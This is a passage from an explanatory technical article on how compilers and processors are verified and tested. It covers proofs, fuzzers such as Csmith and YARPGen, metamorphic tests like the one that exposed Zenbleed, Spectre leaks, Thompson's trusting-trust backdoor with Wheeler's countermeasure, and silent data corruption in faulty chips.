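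The more unusual decision was to drop coverage-driven testing for this cluster. In such testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until nearly all of those situations have occurred, hoping that the inputs will also trigger situations nobody thought of. Kaivola and colleagues argue that proof saves much testing only when it replaces coverage-driven testing for a whole cluster. If engineers prove only part of a design, testers still need to exercise that part to reach unforeseen cases around it.

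Intel kept some simpler tests early in the project, along with simulation of the whole chip against a reference model. But the whole-chip simulation ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion cycles per second. All the simulation Intel's servers did before manufacture equaled a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

The verification took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. A conventional testing team for such a cluster would have been about the same size or slightly smaller. Engineers reran a selection of the proofs every night, which caught most of the design errors, and the full set every week. Five bugs got past them:

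| Bug | Who caught it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when the chip passed negative infinity directly to a store operation | Tests on manufactured chips | The specification left this case open |
| One thread's mode setting overwrote the other's when both changed at once | Tests on manufactured chips | The team had not yet verified this logic |
| Wrong type of error for certain memory accesses | Tests on manufactured chips | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory system, but the protocol was wrong |
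| Wrong precision flag for some very small results | Whole-chip simulation | The circuit and the specification both reused old material and missed the same change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the result of a later comparison | Whole-chip simulation | The team had not yet verified this logic |

Three bugs came from wrong or incomplete specifications, two from unfinished work, and none from a false proof. Three bugs reached manufactured chips, the fewest for any of the processor's clusters. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because symbolic simulation works best on self-contained calculations like these, and Intel could reuse proofs and experience from earlier chips.

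Intel has since also used symbolic simulation to look for possible data leaks, which became a more pressing concern after the Spectre attacks. In conference slides, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that it revealed previously unknown ways the execution cluster might leak data.

### Comparing a pipeline with its ISA

The Core i7 proofs establish what the execution cluster does with the microinstructions it receives. Engineers also have to show that the whole processor refines its ISA. The processor is hard to compare with the ISA because the ISA has no state that corresponds to a pipeline full of unfinished instructions.

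Jerry Burch and David Dill published a solution in 1994. They stop the flow of new instructions and let the unfinished ones complete, after which the visible registers can be compared with the ISA. From the same starting state, the verifier follows two routes:

1. Let the pipeline take in one more instruction, then let everything finish.
2. Let everything finish, then execute that one instruction as the ISA specifies.

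If both routes always end with the same visible state, then by induction the pipeline agrees with the ISA on programs of any length. (When the pipeline has to wait and takes in nothing, the second route executes nothing either.)

Suppose register r1 holds 0, r2 holds 2, r3 holds 3 and r5 holds 10. The instruction `r1 = r2 + r3` is still in the pipeline, and the next one is `r4 = r1 + r5`. On the second route, r1 becomes 5 before the next instruction starts, so r4 is 15. On the first route, the next instruction needs r1 before the pipeline has stored the 5, so a correct pipeline sends the 5 directly from the adder to that instruction. If the designer forgot that connection, the instruction uses the old 0, r4 becomes 10, and the comparison fails.

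The verifier uses variables for the register contents and assumes only that the adder gives equal outputs for equal inputs. This is usually enough, because both routes should perform the same calculations on the same numbers. The solver also never has to analyze the inside of a multiplier. But the starting state could be any combination of register values, including combinations that never occur in practice. Engineers have to find conditions that exclude those, much as Intel's team did for its control logic. Burch and Dill tried the method on a simple pipeline. In a large out-of-order processor, hundreds of unfinished instructions would have to complete on each route, and the formulas would become far too large.

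In 2016 Alastair Reid and his colleagues at Arm described ISA-Formal, which checks one instruction at a time. When an instruction completes, the checker compares the processor's registers with the values that Arm's formal model of its instruction set gives for it. The instructions before and after it can be anything, so the check also exposes bugs that appear only in unusual sequences. A program translates the model into Verilog, so commercial verification tools can read it alongside the design.

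ISA-Formal uses bounded model checking. The tool makes one copy of the circuit for each clock cycle, feeds the register values from each copy into the next, and uses a solver to determine whether any inputs can make the check fail within that many cycles of start-up. If such inputs exist, the engineer gets a complete failing sequence. If none exist within 20 cycles, a bug could still appear in the 21st, the same limit that Alive2 has with loops. Reid and his colleagues applied ISA-Formal to eight Arm processors, from simple microcontrollers to out-of-order designs, and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation.

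Smaller processors allow stronger results. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof that isn't limited to a fixed number of cycles, for a small processor whose hardware checks that programs use pointers only within their permitted bounds. The proof uses the official formal model of the processor's ISA as its specification. Engineers had to write the supporting conditions by hand, which requires understanding the processor's design in detail, and Arm's processors are much more complex.

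## How are bugs found when nobody knows the right answer?

Engineers have proved only a few compilers and parts of some processors correct, so most checking still means running tests. Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the result is right. People who write tests by hand work out the expected results in advance, which is slow, and they tend to cover only the cases they think of.

A fuzzer generates random tests and can produce millions of cases that nobody would think of. But when the test is a random program of several thousand lines, nobody knows what it should print, which is called the oracle problem. A compiler crash is an obvious bug, but a miscompiled program may just print a different number, with no sign that it is wrong.

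Testers have two main ways to find bugs without knowing the right answer. In differential testing, they run the same input through several implementations and investigate any disagreement. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way whose effect on the output they know, and check for that effect. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 20 can compare the results from two mathematics libraries, or use one library to compute the sines of 20 and −20 and check that they differ only in sign. Either check can show that a result is wrong without revealing the right one.

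### Random programs with only one meaning

Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, uses differential testing. Each program it generates ends by combining the values of its global variables into one number, a checksum, and printing it. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. If two compilers produce the same checksum and a third produces a different one, the third is probably wrong.

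Comparing compilers this way works only if the C standard allows exactly one result for the test program. If a program overflows a signed integer, two correct compilers may print different numbers. The 1999 version of the standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as which function argument to evaluate first. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines of code comes from avoiding all of these.

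Csmith avoids some undefined behaviors by construction, for example by giving every variable a value when it declares it. For others, it adds checks to the generated program. Instead of a plain `a + b`, the program calls a small function that does the addition only if the sum fits. Similarly, a remainder operation forces array positions into range.

The remaining cases require Csmith to analyse the program while writing it. Suppose it is about to write `p + func()`, and `func` may change `p`. The result would depend on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. Loops are harder, because a later line can make an earlier one unsafe:

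```
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
  *p = 3;
  p = 0;
}
```

When Csmith generated `*p = 3`, `p` pointed to `i`, so the line was safe. But the last line of the loop set `p` to null, so a second pass would write through a null pointer. Csmith therefore analyses the whole loop again after generating it, and deletes statements from the end until the program is safe.

### Where the compiler bugs were

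Most of the bugs that Csmith exposed were in GCC and LLVM:

| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the source code | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end, which optimises the IR | 49 | 75 |
| Back end, which produces machine code | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

The results in the table partly reflect the design of Csmith, which Yang and colleagues built to exercise the middle end. But *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) cites two other studies of GCC and LLVM that also found optimisation to be the most error-prone phase.

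The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test a compiler makes before it applies an optimisation. One version of LLVM simplified conditions of the form `x == c1 || x < c2`, where `c1` and `c2` are constants. If `c1` is less than `c2`, the first comparison is redundant, because any `x` equal to `c1` also passes the second. LLVM wrongly applied this rule to `x == 0 || x < -3`. Zero is not less than −3, but the safety check compared the two as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293. The optimised program tested only `x < -3`, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0.

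Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find. Adding 10,000 of the random programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of GCC's lines that the tests ran only slightly, from 75.13% to 75.58%. Most of the bugs must therefore have been in code that the existing tests already ran, but not with the values or combinations that made it fail.

A fuzzer finds fewer bugs as developers fix the ones it can reach. By July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, could run a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a single failure. But *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports that a new generator that works differently found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. YARPGen avoids undefined behaviour without adding checks to the program, so the optimiser works on plain arithmetic. It also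 tracks values as it writes the program, so it can predict the correct output without a second compiler to compare against. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, also by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a later version that concentrates on loops and found another 122 bugs.

### Changing code that never runs

Metamorphic testing of a compiler needs pairs of programs that must give the same output. It is hard to rewrite a large program without changing what it does for any input. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) made this easier by requiring the same output only on particular inputs. Their tool, Orion, works in three steps:

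1. Run a program on a chosen input and record which statements execute.
2. Delete some of the statements that did not execute, chosen at random.
3. Compile the new version, run it on the same input and compare the outputs.

The deleted code never ran on that input, so removing it can't change the output or introduce undefined behaviour. But the compiler isn't given the input, so it has to compile the whole program correctly, and it may optimise the program quite differently after the deletions.

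One of the original programs came from GCC's test suite. It passes three-byte structures to a function that checks every byte and aborts if one is wrong. The bytes are always correct, so the calls to `abort` never run, and Orion deleted five of them. The new version failed when Clang compiled it with optimisation. The function had become short enough for Clang to copy it into its caller, which exposed the structures to two more optimisations. The first, global value numbering, combined reads of separate bytes into one four-byte read. The second treated reading past the end of a three-byte structure as undefined behaviour and left out instructions that fill in the structure. As with branches on poison, the two optimisations relied on incompatible rules.

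Another variant made GCC produce an endless loop from a program that should stop immediately. The program contained the calculation `2147483647 - b` in an inner loop that never ran. Orion had deleted the statements in that loop that changed `b`, so GCC moved the calculation out of the loop, where it did run. When `b` reached −1, the subtraction overflowed, and GCC treated the overflow as undefined behaviour in the original program. LLVM uses poison values to handle calculations that are moved early like this.

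Over eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 bugs that the developers of GCC and LLVM confirmed. Ninety-five made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 crashed it, and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. Of the 79 bugs in GCC, 66 were in its two optimisation stages. LLVM's developers did not label bugs consistently enough for a similar count.

Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, but it relied on Csmith for nearly all its starting programs. These averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 never ran, and none had triggered a bug before Orion changed it. *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation* (Sun and Su, 2016) describes a later method that also changes code that does run.

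### Shrinking a failing program

Csmith exposed the most compiler crashes with programs of about 81 KB, which is thousands of lines. Compiler developers ignore reports of wrong code with programs that long because they can't tell whether the compiler or the program is at fault, so testers have to shorten the program first. A reduction tool deletes part of the program and checks whether the failure still occurs. If it does, the tool keeps the shorter version. Otherwise, it restores the deleted part and tries deleting another. This usually leaves a few lines.

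Deleting code can introduce undefined behaviour. If the tool shortens `int x = 5;` to `int x;`, the program reads a variable that has no value. It may still print different results under two compilers, so the reduction seems to have worked, even though both compilers are correct. Le and colleagues used compiler warnings, analysis tools and CompCert's C interpreter to reject such versions.

Finding a real bug can be useless if the program that triggers it can't be reduced well. Le and colleagues also ran Orion on existing open-source programs and found many inconsistencies, but they could reduce only one, a GCC crash, enough to report it.

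### What 200,000 clean tests show about an AI-written compiler

The same tools work on compilers that no person wrote. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote Claude's C Compiler (CCC) in Rust. In an early test by others, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen on CCC in a loop, shortened each program that exposed a failure, and gave the short version to OpenAI's Codex so it could fix the compiler.

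One of the reduced programs divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3. It should print 1,119,164,001, but it printed something else when compiled with CCC. Codex described a bug that is the likely cause. CCC had a fast replacement for division by a constant that was valid only for values up to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, but CCC also used it for larger unsigned numbers.

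After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests and about 200,000 Csmith tests found no more miscompilations. Codex made only one serious mistake, when Regehr gave it a poorly reduced program that contained undefined behaviour. He noticed and discarded the result.

These runs are strong evidence about the kinds of program the two tools write. If one YARPGen program in 67,000 still failed, a run of 200,000 would have only about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the true rate is probably lower. Before the fixes, it was about one in 20. The Csmith result also tests whether the fixes were general. Codex had seen only YARPGen failures, so if it had merely patched those cases, Csmith should have kept finding bugs. Regehr points out that success was not guaranteed, because the compiler could have been so specialised for its original tests that no small set of changes would have made it work for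 C in general.

However, both tools generate only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that bugs remain outside it. He also didn't try to understand the fixes, so he can't say whether they are good code. A clean run also doesn't mean CCC is as good as GCC or LLVM. The bugs found were basic mistakes about C, such as mishandling the conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, and he says a serious compiler would not have them. In production compilers, most of the bugs that random testing finds are in the optimisers, and CCC does hardly any optimisation.

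### Comparing a chip with a reference model

Chip designers also use differential testing. Before manufacture, they run random programs on both a simulation of the RTL and a reference model (a plain simulator of the ISA), then compare the values in registers and memory. This is called co-simulation. Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *SoK* that hardware fuzzers typically find bugs this way.

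Designers also need to know when they have tested enough, so they set goals for coverage, the share of the design that the tests have exercised. They can count the lines of RTL exercised, for example, or the signals that have switched between 0 and 1. They can also check whether the tests have exercised the control signals of multiplexers, circuits that pass on one of several inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any test that increases coverage and changes it further to make new tests.

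High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will find bugs, because a circuit can work in one situation and fail in another. In *SimFuzz*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 42 tests that had exposed bugs in earlier processors. Those tests alone covered 66.4% of multiplexers, about as many as 1,000 programs from a leading generator did. The team replaced instructions with similar ones but left the jumps and branches alone, so that the programs would still reach the interesting parts. They found 17 bugs in three open-source processor designs, 14 of them new.

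### The same program with and without fences

A finished chip runs programs far faster than any simulation, but testers can see little of what happens inside it. They also can't treat a crash as a sign of a bug, because crashing may be the correct response to a random program. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, dealt with both problems when he tested AMD processors in 2023.

To guide his fuzzer, as Ormandy explains in *Zenbleed*, he used performance counters, which processors include to count internal events. These showed him which random programs made the chip do something unusual. For an oracle, he ran each program in two forms on the same chip. The second form contained extra instructions called fences, which make the processor finish certain kinds of pending work before it continues:

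```
store ebx                  store ebx
                           fence
rotate dh                  rotate dh
                           fence
subtract rax from r10      subtract rax from r10
```

The ISA requires both forms to end with the same values in registers and memory. They run very differently inside the chip, because the fences leave little room for reordering and speculation. If the final states differ, there is a bug in the parts of the chip that the ISA is supposed to hide. This is a metamorphic test, and it doesn't require a second processor or a model of the one being tested.

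The bug it exposed, Zenbleed, affected AMD's Zen 2 processors. They have wide registers that programs often use to handle text, and an instruction that sets the upper half of these registers to zero. To save time, the chip marks the upper half as zero instead of storing zeros, and releases the storage for other uses. If the chip ran this instruction because of a wrong prediction, it has to undo the change. Under rare conditions it did this by removing the mark, although the storage might already contain other data. A program could then read data from other programs on the same processor core, including passwords. AMD fixed the problem with an update to its microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out more complicated instructions.

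The same method helped find a bug in several generations of Intel processors later that year. *The Reptar CPU Vulnerability* (Ormandy, 2023) reports that the processors should have ignored a redundant prefix on an instruction that copies memory, but the prefix could make them jump to unexpected places or stop with an error.

The test misses any mistake that occurs both with and without fences. The Pentium's faulty division table, for example, would have given the same wrong quotient either way.

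Lenzen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built on Ormandy's method in *Fuzzilicon*. They preferred his method to comparing different processors, which raises false alarms where the designs legitimately differ and misses flaws the designs share. Their main addition was to count how often individual parts of the microcode ran on an Intel processor from the Goldmont family, which they did by patching the microcode through an undocumented debugging mode. The fuzzer could then favour programs that reached new parts. A separate computer controlled the tests and restarted the processor whenever it froze.

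Fuzzilicon produced five significant findings, including two previously unknown vulnerabilities involving speculation in microcode. Without human help, it also rediscovered a class of vulnerabilities that researchers had found by hand. But it reached only 16.27% of the places in the microcode where it could attach a counter, and it depends on access that outsiders don't have on most processors.

### When the reference can't find the bug

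Ormandy's method compares a chip only with itself, so designers still need a reference model to check what each instruction computes. Jia, You and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models miss. *VSPECTOR* presents their tool, which compares a chip's RTL directly with the written standard for RISC-V, an ISA that anyone may use.

A language model first extracts 5,798 individual rules from the standard. For each rule that applies to a chip, the model searches the RTL for the relevant code, requests more if needed, and checks whether the code breaks the rule. Two further reviews check the results for mistakes, one against the standard and the other against the RTL. On two open-source processors, CVA6 and XiangShan, these reviews reduced 1,083 suspected violations to 217. The researchers checked the 217 by hand and confirmed 148, which came from 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. By September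 2026 the chips' developers had fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11. The whole run cost $909.

Jia and colleagues also ran DiveFuzz, a leading fuzzer, for 24 hours on each chip. It tried 362,368 programs and found two of the 73 bugs, neither of them new. This isn't a complete comparison, because the list contains only bugs that VSpector found, and DiveFuzz found four others that VSpector had missed. A day is also a short time for a fuzzer. But on XiangShan, more time would not have helped with most of the bugs. The researchers compared the chip's 25 bugs with the source code of NEMU, its reference model:

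| NEMU's behaviour | Bugs | Can comparison with NEMU find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same bug | 9 | No |
| Simplified, so the test never compares it | 7 | No |
| Correct | 9 | Yes, if a test triggers the bug |

One of the seven bugs in the second row involves counters that track events inside the processor. When a counter overflows, the chip should set a bit that requests an interrupt, so that software can respond. XiangShan sends this request for only one clock cycle. If software writes to the register containing the bit in that cycle, the write takes priority and the request is lost. By then the chip has marked the counter as overflowed, which blocks any further request.

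NEMU's counters always read zero, a simplification the standard permits. They never overflow, so NEMU never sets the bit. A direct comparison would therefore raise a false alarm whenever the chip correctly requested an interrupt. To prevent this, XiangShan's test software copies the bit from the chip into NEMU. But when the chip wrongly leaves the bit at 0, the software copies that 0 too, so the comparison misses the error.

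The nine bugs in the last row are hard to trigger. One involves an instruction that makes the chip discard old memory addresses belonging to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the chip with others. The chip stores a 14-bit number for each virtual machine but compares it with 16 bits of the instruction's input. Under the standard, the chip should ignore the two extra bits. If either of them is 1, nothing matches and the old addresses stay in use. A random program would expose this bug only if it switched on two-stage address translation, used an address, changed the entry that translates it, ran the instruction with one of those two bits set to 1, and then used the address again.

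VSpector needs no test program because it reads the design. But about a third of the violations it reported were wrong, and nobody knows how many real ones it missed. The same language model made the first judgement and both reviews, so it could repeat its own misreadings.

### Programs that fail together

The team that develops XiangShan also maintains NEMU, which may help explain why the two shared nine bugs. In the 1980s, some designers of safety-critical systems used separate teams, hoping to avoid shared bugs. In this approach, called N-version programming, several teams independently write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form for its wing flaps, in which the system disconnected if its two programs disagreed.

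Estimates of the reliability of multi-version programming had usually assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested 28th version.

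Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply about 127 such tests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed 936. By chance, they should have failed together on about 0.3 tests (323 × 936 / 1,000,000), but version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed.

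The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but rounding gives a different answer in borderline cases. More than one forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and these programmers checked only the first. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They don't blame either mistake on the specification.

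Knight and Leveson were cautious about how far their result applies. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the result might not hold for other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculated, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

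Compilers have so far looked better in this respect. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most bugs are in optimisations of the intermediate representation, and each compiler has its own. But they would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming versions are independent when failures must be extremely rare. Independence has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Those versions may be even less independent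 than the students' programs, since language models can share mistakes too.

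## What can still go wrong after a proof or a clean test run?

A correctness proof compares two descriptions, such as a chip's RTL and its ISA. A real computer can still go wrong in several ways, all of which have happened: the specification can omit something important, the proof can rely on a false assumption about the computer's surroundings, the tools that built or checked the system can be faulty, or the physical chip can differ from its design.

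### Secrets that leak through timing

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that worked on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The attacks can extract secrets even from a chip that follows its ISA exactly. The best-known example, from Paul Kocher and his colleagues, needs only two lines of ordinary code in the program under attack:

```
if (x < size)
  y = table[list[x] * 4096];
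```

The first line stops callers from reading past the end of `list`. Suppose a secret byte with the value 83 lies somewhere beyond that end. An attacker can choose `x` and can also read `table`, none of which is yet in the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with a valid `x`, so that the processor comes to predict that the test will succeed.
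2. The attacker then picks an `x` for which `list[x]` is the secret byte. If `size` isn't in the cache, the processor has to wait for main memory, so it runs ahead on its prediction.
3. On this path it reads the 83, then reads `table` at position 83 × 4096, which copies that part of `table` into the cache.
4. The value of `size` arrives, the test fails, and the processor discards the results of the extra work.
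5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 positions in `table` that a byte could have selected. Position 83 × 4096 responds much faster than the others, which reveals the secret.

After step 4, the registers and memory contain exactly what the ISA requires. A proof that the chip refines its ISA would succeed, because the ISA doesn't cover the cache or how long an instruction takes.

Refinement doesn't protect secrets. If a specification allows an operation to take either one or two microseconds, a chip that takes one when a secret bit is 0 and two when it is 1 is a valid refinement, because the specification allows each run. The leak shows only when someone compares two runs.

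In 2021 Marco Guarnieri, Boris Köpf and their colleagues proposed leakage contracts, which add to the ISA a description of what a program may reveal as it runs. Under one such contract, a program may reveal the branches it would take and the memory addresses it would use if its instructions ran one at a time, in order. A processor satisfies the contract if, whenever two runs reveal the same information under it, an attacker who observes the cache and measures timing can't tell them apart.

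Two runs of the code above, with the same out-of-range `x` but secrets of 83 and 84, show how this contract applies. If the instructions run in order, the test fails both times and the program never touches `table`, so both runs produce the same list. But a chip that speculates leaves different parts of `table` in its cache in each run, so it violates the contract. A weaker contract adds the addresses used on wrongly predicted paths to the list. The same chip might satisfy that one, but then programmers, rather than the chip's designers, are responsible for preventing the leak, for example with a fence after the test.

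Engineers can test whether a processor satisfies one of these contracts, or prove that it does. Revizor, a tool from 2022, runs random programs with pairs of inputs on commercial processors and reports any pair that should look the same under the contract but doesn't. LeaVe, from 2023, proves that a processor's RTL satisfies a contract, but its evaluation covered only small open-source designs that execute instructions in order.

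Fixing a leak through speculation can make programs much slower. Google (2023) compares Zenbleed with Downfall, a flaw in six generations of Intel's Core processors. Zenbleed put wrong data in registers that programs can read, so a fuzzer could find it, and fixing it had no significant effect on speed. Downfall leaked data through speculation, and a researcher found it by analysing how the chip works internally. Intel's fix blocks some of that speculation, which slows programs by up to 50%, depending on what they do.

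### When the model of the machine is wrong

A proof about compiled code relies on a model of the machine that will run it. For Axon, the compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean, this model is about 500 lines long and describes the Arm instructions the compiler uses. In Arm hardware, x18 is an ordinary register, but macOS reserves it, so a program that stores a value there can't rely on getting it back.

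Axon's register allocator used x18, although the operating system's rules forbid it. Rinard reports that a test exposed the mistake when a program compiled with Axon gave a different result from a reference version. He thinks a proof could easily have missed it, because a model of the hardware has no obvious place for an operating system rule. Axon now has an explicit check that keeps programs from using x18 and two registers reserved for the linker.

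Axon's model also rounds differently from the hardware. Arm processors have an instruction that multiplies two floating-point numbers and adds a third. The chip rounds only the final result, whereas Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, if both calculated 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 to three significant decimal digits, the model would round the exact product, 1.5129, to 1.51 and get 0. The chip would subtract 1.51 from the exact product and get 0.0029. A program that tests whether the answer is zero would take one branch in the model and the other on the chip.

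One of Axon's optimisations replaces a separate multiplication and addition with the fused multiply-add instruction. Axon's proof assumes that this instruction rounds twice, but the real machine rounds once, so the optimisation can change what a program prints. The proof can't reveal the problem because it uses the same definition of the instruction throughout. CompCert's developers had a similar problem when they left the 16-bit limit out of their model of PowerPC assembly.

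### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Everything that must be right for a verification result to mean what it says is called the trusted base. CompCert's includes:

| Part of the trusted base | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Formal definitions of C and of the assembly language | Make the theorem about the wrong languages |
| C preprocessor and the unproved parts of the front end | Give the proved passes a different program from the one the user wrote |
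| Code that prints the assembly, then the assembler and linker | Turn correct assembly into wrong machine code |
| Kernel of the Rocq proof assistant | Accept a false proof |
| Rocq's translation of CompCert into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | Produce a compiler that differs from the proved one |
| Operating system and processor that run all of these | Corrupt any of the steps |

The kernel is a small but real concern. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. A kernel bug matters only if a proof depends on it, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to. Users can reduce some of the other risks. For example, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool that compares the finished executable with the assembly code CompCert produced.

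Axon's trusted base includes about 1,930 lines of its own code, or 5% of the total. These are the definitions of the source language and the machine, the parser, and the code that prints the assembly. Rinard read them and found them broadly plausible but did not audit them rigorously. Axon's users must also trust Lean, the assembler, the linker, the operating system and the hardware.

### A backdoor that isn't in the source code

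Someone can also sabotage part of a trusted base. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how a compiler can contain a backdoor that nobody can find by reading the compiler's source code. The method relies on many compilers being written in the language they compile, so people use the existing version to build the next one.

Thompson first added a rule to the C compiler's source. Whenever the compiler compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a secret password as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another rule. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both rules into the new compiler.

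He then compiled this source once, installed the resulting binary, and deleted both rules from the source. The installed binary still contained the rules. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use that binary, which put the rules back. The backdoor could survive any number of rebuilds without appearing in the source of either the compiler or the login program.

Attackers have used related methods. In 2009 antivirus companies found Induc, a virus that altered a library in the Delphi programming tools. Every program a developer built with the altered tools carried the virus and could infect the tools of any other Delphi developer who ran it.

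A proof about a compiler's source doesn't rule out such a backdoor, because the running compiler is a binary that some other program produced. If the OCaml compiler had a backdoor that recognised CompCert, people would be running a different compiler from the one Leroy's team proved correct. CakeML's developers avoided relying on a separate compiler in this way by compiling theirs inside a proof assistant, but the proof assistant is also a program that somebody had to compile.

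### Building the same compiler twice

David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect Thompson's backdoor in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler's binary, the source it supposedly came from, and a second, unrelated compiler for the same language:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. This gives a new working compiler.
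2. Compile the same source again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The compiler from step 1 will not match the suspect binary, because the unrelated compiler chooses different instructions. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both are compiled from the same source, so they should produce identical output when they compile that source. The suspect produces a copy of itself, and the compiler from step 1 produces the result of step 2, so those two files should match exactly. If the suspect contains Thompson's backdoor and the unrelated compiler doesn't, the result of step 2 is clean and the files differ.

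The main assumption is that the unrelated compiler doesn't contain a backdoor that recognises this particular source. It can have ordinary bugs, because a bug that affected the result would almost certainly make the files differ, causing a false alarm rather than a missed attack. In Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler called tcc, ordinary bugs in tcc made the files differ at first. Testers who don't fully trust their second compiler can repeat the procedure with a third, and an attacker would then need to have corrupted all of them in advance.

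The compiler has to produce the same output every time, so it can't put things like the current time in its files. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to check the source, because a backdoor written there would appear in both files. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, using Intel's compiler as the second compiler, and the files matched.

### Correct designs on faulty chips

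All of this assumes that the processor works as designed. Manufacturers make millions of copies of each design, and some copies have physical defects. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files to one core of one processor. Before decompressing a file, the software used a power function to calculate its size, and it skipped any file with a size of zero. When the engineers tested the whole-number part of 1.1^53, this core returned 0 instead of 156, although it computed 1.1^52 correctly. The machine's logs showed no sign of a fault, and the engineers had to reduce 430,000 lines of assembly to a 60-line test to find the faulty instruction.

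Engineers call this silent data corruption, because the program finishes normally with a wrong result. Estimates of how many processors are affected have become more precise:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Google researchers, 2021 | A few faulty cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta, 2025 | About one fault per thousand devices |
| Google researchers, 2025 | About 1,000 chips per million, ranging from 318 to 1,857 on 11 types of machine |

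The first estimate comes from Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, and the second from an article by Meta (2025) on its AI hardware. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures, in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that manufacturing tests miss, including defects that only cause crashes, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. More testing by manufacturers has not clearly reduced silent errors in newer generations of chips. The true rates may be higher, since Google counts only the faulty chips it finds.

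These chips give correct results most of the time. On two of the machine types, the median faulty processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. A company with a million processors would have about 1,000 faulty ones. If each made errors at that rate, the company would get about 20 wrong results a day. Google found a similar rate, 916,000 per billion hours, on defective AI chips that were training models.

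Meta describes two ways such errors can affect AI training. A calculation may produce a value that isn't a valid number, which spreads through later calculations until the run stops. Or the error may produce an ordinary-looking number that slightly corrupts the updates to the model's weights. Training then seems to continue normally, and engineers may need weeks or months to notice that the model isn't improving.

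Finding the cause is also hard. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, and for 36% of those the manufacturers couldn't reproduce any fault. Another 29% had passed the manufacturer's tests when new but failed the same tests when they came back. Engineers also have to rule out software, because a compiler bug can produce wrong answers too. One did in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models got worse for some users.

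### How Google and Meta screen their processors

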